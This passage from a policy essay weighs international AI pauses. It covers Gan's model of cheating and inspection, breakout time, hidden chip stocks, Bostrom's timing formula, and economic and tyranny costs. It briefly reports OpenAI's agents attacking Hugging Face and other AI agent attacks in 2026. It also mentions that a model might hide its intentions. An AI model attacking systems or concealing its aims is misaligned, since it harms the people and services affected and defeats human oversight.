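After two years each country has 16 times as many chips, and a follower that began to cheat then could do its own research four times as fast as at the start. It would catch the paused leader in 5.74 months, compared with 12 if it had cheated at the start. Research that is four times as fast cuts the time by only about half because extra chips don't speed up copying.

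An inspection system that is fast enough at first can become too slow. At the start of the pause, if inspectors need ten months to discover a secret project, the leader still has time to respond. A year later, a cheater needs only 8.61 months to catch up, so the same inspectors would find the project after the leader had lost its lead.

### When inspection costs more than the agreement is worth

Gan then asks whether each government would choose to keep the agreement. Each possible outcome has a value that combines survival, control over the future and the costs of development.

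| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If its rival finds out in time and restarts its own program, both countries are racing and the cheater gets only 1.0. With a probability p of discovery, honesty pays at least as well as cheating if

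2.5 ≥ p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

which means that p must be at least 32%. Inspectors don't need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat, but they have to reach this probability before the cheater catches up. The probability of discovery is

p = 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>

where w is the number of months available and m is the average number of discoveries per month that inspection would produce. If w is half as long, m has to be twice as high.

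Better inspection costs more, and neither country will spend more on inspection than it gains from the agreement. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing. At the cost Gan assumes, that gain is enough to pay for inspectors who would take 18 months on average to uncover a secret project, but not for faster ones.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheater needs to catch up | Average months to discovery needed to deter cheating | Worth the cost? |
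|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31.3 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 26.8 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 18.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15.0 | No |

Once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, both governments would rather race than pay for the agreement's inspections, even though inspectors could still deter cheating.

This date depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table below changes one assumption in the main example, which has a planned pause of 36 months.

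| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The honest country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Copying supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81% | 2.5 |
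| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does not copy | Never |

Shared safety research makes pausing together safer, lowering the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8% in the example. Governments then have less reason to cheat and will pay more for inspection. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until too little of the planned pause remains for a cheater to catch up.

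### How much weight the dates can bear

The dates are illustrative because Gan chose or assumed the inputs. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. Compute also grows fourfold a year in the model, faster than the actual global rate of 2.6-fold.

A higher, more realistic risk of catastrophe could make an agreement harder to reach. The main example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the scenario on which Gan bases the rest of the model assumes 80%. At 80%, a government that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement can hold from then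 until month 10.4.

Inspections that deter a rival who weighs the gains from cheating may not stop one who cheats anyway. At the minimum level of inspection, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times as much as the two countries would be willing to pay for.

Gan probably makes the agreement look more fragile than it is by treating the cheater as having won once it passes the paused leader. In this example, the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first if it restarts when the 36-month pause ends. The cheater's lead of a few months matters a great deal if it can use that lead at once, for example to disable its rival's computers, and much less if it can't.

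The general result is more reliable than any date. If chips keep accumulating during a pause, a secret project can move faster the longer the pause lasts, however much the two governments value winning. This is a serious problem for Plan A, whose pause lasts about five years. Plan A lets compute grow and Chinese companies catch up, both of which shorten the time to respond in Gan's model. Defending the plan would require showing that inspection inside data centers is much cheaper or faster than Gan assumes.

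### What a freeze on chips would change

In Gan's equations, the follower's own research at a given level of capability speeds up during the pause by the factor

e<sup>γd</sup>

where d is the number of months since the pause began and γ is half the growth rate of compute. If the stock of chips stops growing, γ is zero and the factor is always 1. A secret project launched in the third year is then no faster than one launched on the first day.

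Gan doesn't calculate this case, but setting γ to zero and leaving the other inputs unchanged implies that the follower's catch-up time would stay at about 15 months. This is longer than the original 12 months because the cheater's stock of chips doesn't grow during the catch-up either. The agreement needs a catch-up time of only 6.89 months, so compute growth would no longer cause it to fail after a certain date. The same reasoning applies if the leader cheats.

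Slower growth could also make the agreement last longer. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year instead of fourfold, the agreement could hold until about month 29, according to the same equations.

This is a strong argument for limiting the stock of chips as well as their use, and it doesn't depend on how quickly compute advances AI in general. But a freeze has this effect only if the cheater's stock stays fixed. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can now build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex to hide.

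Better methods are harder to keep from a secret project than computing power is. If published research or more capable agents doubled the speed of the project's work each year, they would shorten the time it needs to catch up, just as growing compute does.

### Breakout time

Gan measures how long a cheater needs to overtake a paused rival. Breakout time, by contrast, is how long the cheater needs to build dangerous AI, which may be well beyond anything either country has built.

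The idea comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. Inspectors only had to discover cheating early enough for other governments to act within that year.

A proposal published before the Trump–Xi summit in September 2026 applies this idea to AI. Breakout time here is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one. The proposal would limit AI models so that this time is estimated to be at least two to three years. A model counts as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or carry out attacks with biological weapons.

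The margin is wider than in the Iran deal because AI progress is harder to predict. A better AI model speeds up the research that leads to the next one, whereas having enriched uranium doesn't help to make more, and each pound takes about as much work as the last. The proposal therefore sets a target of three years rather than one, so that if the estimate proves three times too long, the true figure is still a year instead of four months.

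Governments could lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips or by allowing only weaker models, so a tighter limit on one could make up for a looser limit on the other. They would also have to adjust both limits as conditions changed. For example, they might order companies to delete their best models if a much more efficient training method leaked. They would cut the number of chips each party could hold if somebody openly released a model above the limit.

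The proposal estimates that at current rates AI is only one to two years from fully improving itself. To get a margin of two to three years, companies might have to destroy models they already sell, including GPT-6. Even that would have a limited effect, because the best openly released models are six to eight months behind and would remain in circulation. Governments would probably find it easier to agree on fewer chips than to delete products that millions of people use.

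Growing compute would also reduce this margin over time. If research speed doubled every year, as Gan assumes, a project that would take three years if it started when the pause began would take only about 17 months if it started two years later. A two-year margin would shrink to less than ten months.

The Iran deal is a mixed precedent. Setting limits by breakout time was workable, and the deal failed mainly for political reasons. But *Introducing Plan A* counts the fact that it lasted barely two years as a reason to expect agreements between rivals to break down. A long breakout time can't prevent a government from leaving openly, but it does give the others time to prepare.

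### How many chips a cheater could hide

Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the world's existing AI chips. Krueger writes that the analysis behind the hardwired pause suggests they could find more than 99.9%. Plan A's estimate leaves at least 15 times as many chips hidden.

Plan A and Fithian both rely on the size of the largest sites and on business records. Plan A would use chip companies' sales records, and Fithian adds tax records. A business that buys $10 million worth of computers will normally declare them to claim a large tax deduction.

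Records like these should work well for ordinary companies, which have no reason to hide their chips. They are weaker evidence about a government that plans to cheat, since it doesn't need tax deductions and could move chips before an agreement takes effect. The traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models also show that restricted chips can reach users the seller's government never approved. No one has tested either estimate in practice, and both come from people who favor the plans that depend on them. The true figure could easily be worse than 98.5%, especially for smuggled chips.

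The importance of the remainder depends on which country hides it. The table applies both percentages to rough national totals at the end of 2025 (14.4 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 2 million for China). It assumes the hidden chips run at half their peak speed. The last column uses the informed guess of 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for a leading 2026 model.

| Who hides what | H100-equivalents | Time to reach MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to match a leading 2026 training run |
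|---|---|---|---|
| China, 0.1% | 2,000 | 6 days | 21 years |
| China, 1.5% | 30,000 | 9 hours | 16 months |
| United States, 0.1% | 14,400 | 19 hours | 3 years |
| United States, 1.5% | 216,000 | 1.3 hours | 10 weeks |

Both countries have more chips now, so the same percentages would leave more of them hidden. Even so, a cheater would gain little by matching an existing model. Mint estimates that training a model well beyond GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The cheater would also need chips for experiments.

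Plan A calculates that a country hiding 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to develop AI that gave it a decisive advantage. The formula for how a smaller stock of chips slows takeoff gives a similar answer. If takeoff took two years with OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents, it would take about 10 years with 216,000 and 46 years with 30,000. But the formula relies on researchers' guesses about a tenfold cut, so it is a poor guide to the cut to 30,000, which is more than fiftyfold.

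Gan's 12 months is the time a follower needs to overtake a paused leader, while the decade is the time a small hidden project would need to reach superintelligence. Gan's follower is no better equipped than that project. It does its own research at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, which is about 13% of the speed the leader could manage. But it starts only six months behind and copies most of what it needs to catch up. Once it passes the leader, it has nothing left to copy and must rely on its own research. A small hidden project could therefore overtake a paused leader fairly soon and still be many years from superintelligence.

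Small hidden sites are more worrying if AI agents do the research. At five copies of a model per H100-equivalent, 2,000 chips could run 10,000 copies at once. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring can't prevent people from finding better methods in a secret data center. Running a model takes so few chips that inspectors would have to monitor nearly every relevant group of chips to be highly confident. By that standard, the difference between 98.5% and 99.9% matters, and even 99.9% might not be enough to enforce a ban on research.

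### The case for keeping a lead

Some people conclude that democracies should build faster because no agreement may ever be reliable enough. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a careful version of this argument. They expect the countries that host the largest data centers to have the most influence over who controls advanced AI and how people use it. If authoritarian governments led, they could use AI to repress people at home and dominate other countries militarily. Such governments would also be more likely to hide failures and silence critics, which would raise the risk of a catastrophic accident.

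On this view, delay is dangerous because the American lead could disappear quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the value of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries and ranked the United States second, behind the United Arab Emirates. A one-year delay would cost an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. It would also drop the United States to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. The team therefore wants governments to speed up permits and grid connections, and democracies to pool their energy, money and supply chains.

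These results give good reason to doubt that a moratorium in one country would reduce the world's compute by much. They are less relevant to a joint limit. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that democracies need a larger share of the build-out rather than a faster build-out overall. If every country froze its stock of chips, the American share would stay the same. The main difficulty would be persuading China to accept a freeze that left it with about a tenth of the world's compute.

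A lead can also make restraint safer, since a country that is well ahead can pause for longer before its rival catches up. In Gan's model, slowing the spread of methods protects that lead more than slowing the rival's growth in compute. Halving the spread delays the follower's catching up by 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity delays it by 1.3 months. Companies could protect their methods better without building more data centers, but Plan A would undermine this by requiring them to publish how they train their models.

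But a lead helps safety only if the leading country is willing to slow down, and so far America's lead has made its government less interested in a deal. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump said in September. A stronger rival may be needed to bring China into serious negotiations, as supporters of building faster could argue, but an unequal deal is also harder to keep. When Gan assumes that the leader would get 60% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower has less to lose by cheating, and the agreement can hold only until month 2.9 instead of month 18.9.

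## What delay would cost and who would gain power

Even a limit that every country obeyed would have drawbacks. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, concede that it would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead in AI, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets during inspections, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race toward superintelligence more dangerous. Their critics think some of the drawbacks are much greater than they admit, especially the deaths that earlier AI might have prevented and the power that enforcement would give to governments.

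### Deaths that earlier AI might prevent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make extinction from AI a serious subject, but he now argues against long delays. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 62 million people die every year. Safe superintelligence might cure aging and keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, compared with about 40 now.

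Suppose the only choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it, and x is the chance that it kills everyone. Building it gives people now alive a longer expected life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Most people who want a delay don't want it to last forever, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. Safety work lowers the risk during the wait, but people keep dying. The best time to launch is

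t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m + r) ÷ (m − n)]

where p is the risk at the start, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m and n are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, waiting doesn't pay. Bostrom sets m at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and n at 1/1,400. The formula then gives these waits:

| Risk at the start | Safety work removes 2% of the remaining risk each year | 10% | 50% | 90% |
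|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only if the risk starts high and safety work progresses fairly slowly. If the work progresses very slowly, waiting usually lowers the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it progresses very quickly, a short wait is enough.

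Bostrom tests several changes to the model. Waits get longer if an extra year is worth less to people who already expect a very long life. Few people, for instance, would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Waits get shorter if life after superintelligence is much better, or if society gives priority to the worst off, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

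### A break-even calculation

Suppose superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a five-year delay would lower that chance to q. Without a delay, a person has an 80% chance of living to see safe superintelligence. With a delay, the person also has to survive the five years, so the two options are equal when

(1 − q) × e<sup>−5m</sup> = 0.8

The same equation works for humanity as a whole if m is the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI. The last column of the table uses Bostrom's formula for the best wait.

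| Who counts | Yearly rate m | How far five years must lower the 20% risk | Best wait if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 10.7 points | 8 months |
| People now alive, at today's death rate | 0.75% | 3.1 points | About 11 years |
| Humanity, including future generations | 0.1% | 0.4 points | 29 years |

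If safety work removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, a five-year delay would lower the risk from 20% to 11.8%, a drop of 8.2 percentage points. That drop is too small to justify the delay at the death rate Bostrom uses, but it is more than twice what would be needed at today's death rate.

The 0.75% figure comes from Carlsmith, who thinks Bostrom's rate is too high. Bostrom's own count of deaths supports Carlsmith, because 62 million deaths a year among 8 billion people is slightly under 0.8%. Bostrom gets 2.5% by assuming that people with an average of 40 years left are equally likely to die in any year, but most will die late in that period. Today's death rate is the better guide for a delay of a few years. It becomes less accurate over decades, as the people now alive grow old. The best wait in the second row is therefore probably somewhat less than 11 years, but the case for hurrying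 is still far weaker than Bostrom's main figures suggest.

Counting future generations makes a longer delay worthwhile, because extinction would prevent all of them from living, while they would lose very little from a few years' delay. But at Carlsmith's rate of 0.1% a year, the risk of extinction from other causes adds up to about 10% over a century. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also considered humanity as a whole and was surprised to find that accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could be rational. This can happen when safety work reduces the danger from AI more slowly than other dangers add up.

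Counting future generations doesn't justify every delay. If the risk from AI started at 1%, a five-year delay would have to remove about half of that risk to be justified. Carlsmith criticizes campaigners who would pause even for a risk that small, or who want something like a formal proof of safety before a pause ends.

Nobody knows how much risk a year of delay would remove, and a year-long limit on compute need not delay superintelligence by a year.

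### Whether only people now alive should count

Bostrom doesn't claim that only existing people matter. He had planned to analyze the interests of future generations too, but writes in a note to the paper's online version that he set this aside and might never do it. Critics think the omission determines the paper's result. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, fears that policymakers will treat the paper as advice, although Bostrom says it supports no particular policy.

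Häggström also doubts that most people would trade a substantial chance of human extinction for a chance to live a thousand years. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk. Carlsmith points out that if Bostrom's model described what people want, they would already be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrived, and they clearly aren't.

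In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom replies that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. But a government can care more about the living and still care a great deal whether humanity survives. Bostrom's simple comparison would also justify killing 96% of people now if the rest could live for 1,400 years, which almost anyone would find monstrous.

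Other readers object that AI could lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls it, and that this risk weakens the case for haste. Some want more research on aging, which could save lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but notes that progress has been slow.

### When a pause would do the most good

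Bostrom advises moving quickly toward AGI and then pausing before deploying it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks or months after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and work with its help. Progress would stay fast for about another year and then slow down. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

One argument against limiting compute early is that it could use up public patience while researchers still had only weaker systems to study. But Bostrom admits that developers may not be able to pause at the right moment if their rivals are only months behind. Governments would have to prepare in advance to stop them, for example by registering chips.

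In *The problem with pausing data centers*, Koopman and Frazier reject even a later pause. They work for the Abundance Institute, which favors rapid technological progress. They argue that people make AI safer by using it, finding its faults and correcting them, and point out that companies ignored the 2023 call for a six-month pause and that the predicted catastrophe never came.

Their argument about learning from use has some merit, but their evidence has not held up. In spring 2026 they wrote that AI had shown no sign of escaping human control, but a few months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They also claimed that supporters of a pause had proposed no workable system of governance in three years. Scher and colleagues had in fact published a detailed draft treaty in November 2025, though it might not work.

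### Dangers that AI might reduce

A pause would leave people exposed for longer to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. Safe superintelligence might design better defenses against new diseases or help governments avoid a war. Carlsmith takes this drawback seriously, partly because AI may be making biological attacks easier. He estimates that the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1%. If it were 1%, a five-year delay would have to lower a 20% risk from AI by 4.1 percentage points, instead of 0.4, to offset the other risks during the delay.

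If governments pause AI after it can help design a weapon but before it can help much with defense, they may prolong an especially dangerous period. Carlsmith sees this as a reason for any pause to begin earlier. Bostrom instead wants any pause after that point to be short.

During a limit on new chips, researchers could still use existing models to find software flaws, watch for outbreaks and develop vaccines, unless governments had scrapped the chips those models run on. Carlsmith notes that the years after superintelligence might also be dangerous, so its arrival might not end all other risks.

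### What a stop would do to the economy

Companies now spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers, somewhat less than 1% of the world's output. The effect on economic growth would depend on whether governments held this spending steady or ended it. Suppose spending has just risen from $750 billion to $1 trillion, adding $250 billion to demand. If governments then held it at $1 trillion, the industry would stop adding to growth, but its workers would keep their jobs and its suppliers would keep their customers. If governments ended it, demand would be $1 trillion lower, a drop four times as large as the recent increase, until those workers and suppliers found other work.

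Most of the loss would fall on a few places, including the United States and Taiwan. Bostrom worries that a pause could bring a recession and general pessimism, and that people would then fight harder over what remained. A recession could also weaken public support for the pause.

Financial markets would react before construction stopped. In September, talk of a pause pushed down the shares of Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Seven technology companies, all deeply involved in AI, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 index of large American companies in early 2026. If their shares fell by 30%, the index would lose about 10% from that alone, and so would many retirement accounts.

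Much of a company's share price reflects profits that investors expect years from now, so a fall in the price doesn't mean an equal loss of goods and services. The fall can still do damage if households spend less or companies can't repay their loans. Loans that depend on income from existing chips would be safer under a freeze on chip production than under a ban on using the chips, because borrowers would have chips they could still use and fewer new competitors.

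A gradual limit announced well in advance would let companies finish current projects and make fewer new commitments. But it would also give them time to rush orders through before the limit took effect, which would add to the stock of chips it was meant to control. A government could reduce that rush by capping yearly sales from the day of the announcement.

### Whether enforcement could lead to tyranny

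Nora Belrose, who also warned of a hardware overhang, thinks a worldwide pause would need institutions so powerful that they could lead to permanent global tyranny. The researcher Matthew Barnett argues that enforcing a ban on AI in every country might require something like a world government. Tax havens survive because each country gains by offering low taxes, and a country that broke an AI ban could gain far more. In his view, dangerous AI would also eventually become cheap enough to train almost anywhere, because chips and methods keep improving. The government would then have to monitor ordinary computers and restrict what researchers could publish.

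When Barnett made this argument in 2023, he accepted that even a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly about to happen, but he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was too weak to justify the risk. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 have strengthened that evidence, though they fall well short of showing that extinction is near.

Supporters of chip controls reply that a few factories and large data centers are easy to regulate. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's rules to US rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, but most people never notice. Alexander expects Plan A's rules to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent. The Trump administration has already ordered some checks. Since January 2026, chipmakers have had to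 verify who some of their customers are and how securely those customers keep the chips.

Home computers would stay outside these rules for now. Plan A estimates that training a single frontier model on them would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and nobody could use that many in secret. If AI caused an economic boom and the production of consumer electronics doubled, governments might have to tax these devices or redesign their chips so that they couldn't train AI. Alexander concedes this drawback, and also that Plan A would end the training of new open-weight models after 2030. He adds that a less idealistic government could adopt that ban but leave out the parts of the plan that spread power.

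Scher and colleagues share Barnett's fear of having to monitor home computers, but they see it as a reason to act early. To gain much time, they would have to slow improvements in methods as well as the fall in computing prices. Suppose a dangerous training run costs $1 billion today, methods get three times as efficient each year, and the price of computation halves every two and a half years. The same run would cost $1 million after about five years. If only the price of computation stopped falling, reaching that price would take a little over six years. If methods also slowed to a gain of 1.5 times a year, it would take 17 years.

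Limiting hardware therefore delays the need for intrusive surveillance only slightly unless it also slows the improvement of methods. If scarce chips slow research enough, governments gain time without watching researchers. Otherwise they have to restrict research directly, and Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research anywhere would be frightening in itself. Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger against bans on research than against inspections of chip factories.

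Doing nothing could also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues warn that if a private company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They think their treaty carries less risk of tyranny, and suggest reducing that risk further by keeping the inspectors' powers narrow, sharing those powers among countries and making the inspectors' work public.

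These safeguards would be easier to arrange within one country than between rivals. Carlsmith points out that an aviation regulator can approve airplanes without building any, and an AI regulator could work the same way. But the United States and China have no neutral authority above them, and neither would want to show its best methods to inspectors who might pass them to the other. They might merge their projects, or one might use military superiority to impose the rules. Carlsmith considers such a concentration of power one of the main ways that restraint could do more harm than good. Bostrom also fears an exemption for national security, which would move AI work into the military, where the public sees less of it.

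### Whether a pause might never end

In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10 to 50% chance that an open-ended legal restriction would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. A government could pass such a ban deliberately, keep extending a temporary one, or set standards that no developer could meet. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, for example, Germany announced a three-month moratorium that became part of a complete exit from nuclear power. Barnett expects something similar with AI, because nobody can prove that a model isn't hiding its intentions.

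Bostrom adds that people may always find a reason to wait a little longer. The officials in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they can expect to live through another delay. Their successors will be in the same position.

The fear that a pause would become permanent conflicts with the objection that rivals would soon break any agreement, since the same pause can't both last forever and collapse. Carlsmith thinks humanity would make a serious mistake if it never built superintelligence, but he doubts that enforcement could be good enough to prevent it forever. An endless pause is more plausible in a single country, where voters and officials could keep a ban in place while other countries went ahead.

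The choice of limit also affects how easily a government could end it. Chip factories that had kept running below full capacity could expand again within a few years. Scrapping their equipment would make a mistake very hard to correct, because the main advantage of dismantling is its long breakout time, meaning the time needed to rebuild. Having the pause expire unless a new vote renewed it would help prevent it from continuing out of habit, but rivals could wait for it to expire.

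### Who gets the chips if production stops

A freeze on production would make existing chips more valuable. A company that owned a million H100-equivalents and rented them out for $2 an hour each would earn about $17.5 billion a year if they were always in use. If scarcity doubled the price, the company would earn another $17.5 billion a year without buying or building anything. The five companies that own most of the world's AI compute would receive most of these gains. OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly rent, would have to pay more once their current contracts ended, and universities and small companies might not be able to afford chips at all.

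Ordinary users might notice the shortage less, because better methods would let each chip serve more requests every year. Service would still improve, but more slowly than if the number of chips kept growing. The limit would most affect companies that needed large numbers of chips for research.

Koopman and Frazier object that limiting data centers would ration progress through politics and give power to the officials who issue permits. A government could avoid choosing among users by letting them bid for chips, but advertisers might then outbid hospitals. It could instead reserve some chips for medicine and safety research, though every industry would then lobby for a share. Neither method is neutral, but today's market isn't either, since it gives most chips to whoever can pay.

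Plan A would give smaller countries a share of compute in return for joining. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. Plan A has an advantage over a freeze because it lets total compute grow, so newcomers can receive new chips. Under a freeze, governments could give newcomers chips only by taking them from others.

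A tax on the extra profits that chip owners earn from scarcity could pay for safety research or compensate workers who lost their jobs. It would also make the freeze easier to lift, because owners who kept those profits would have a strong reason to lobby for a permanent freeze.
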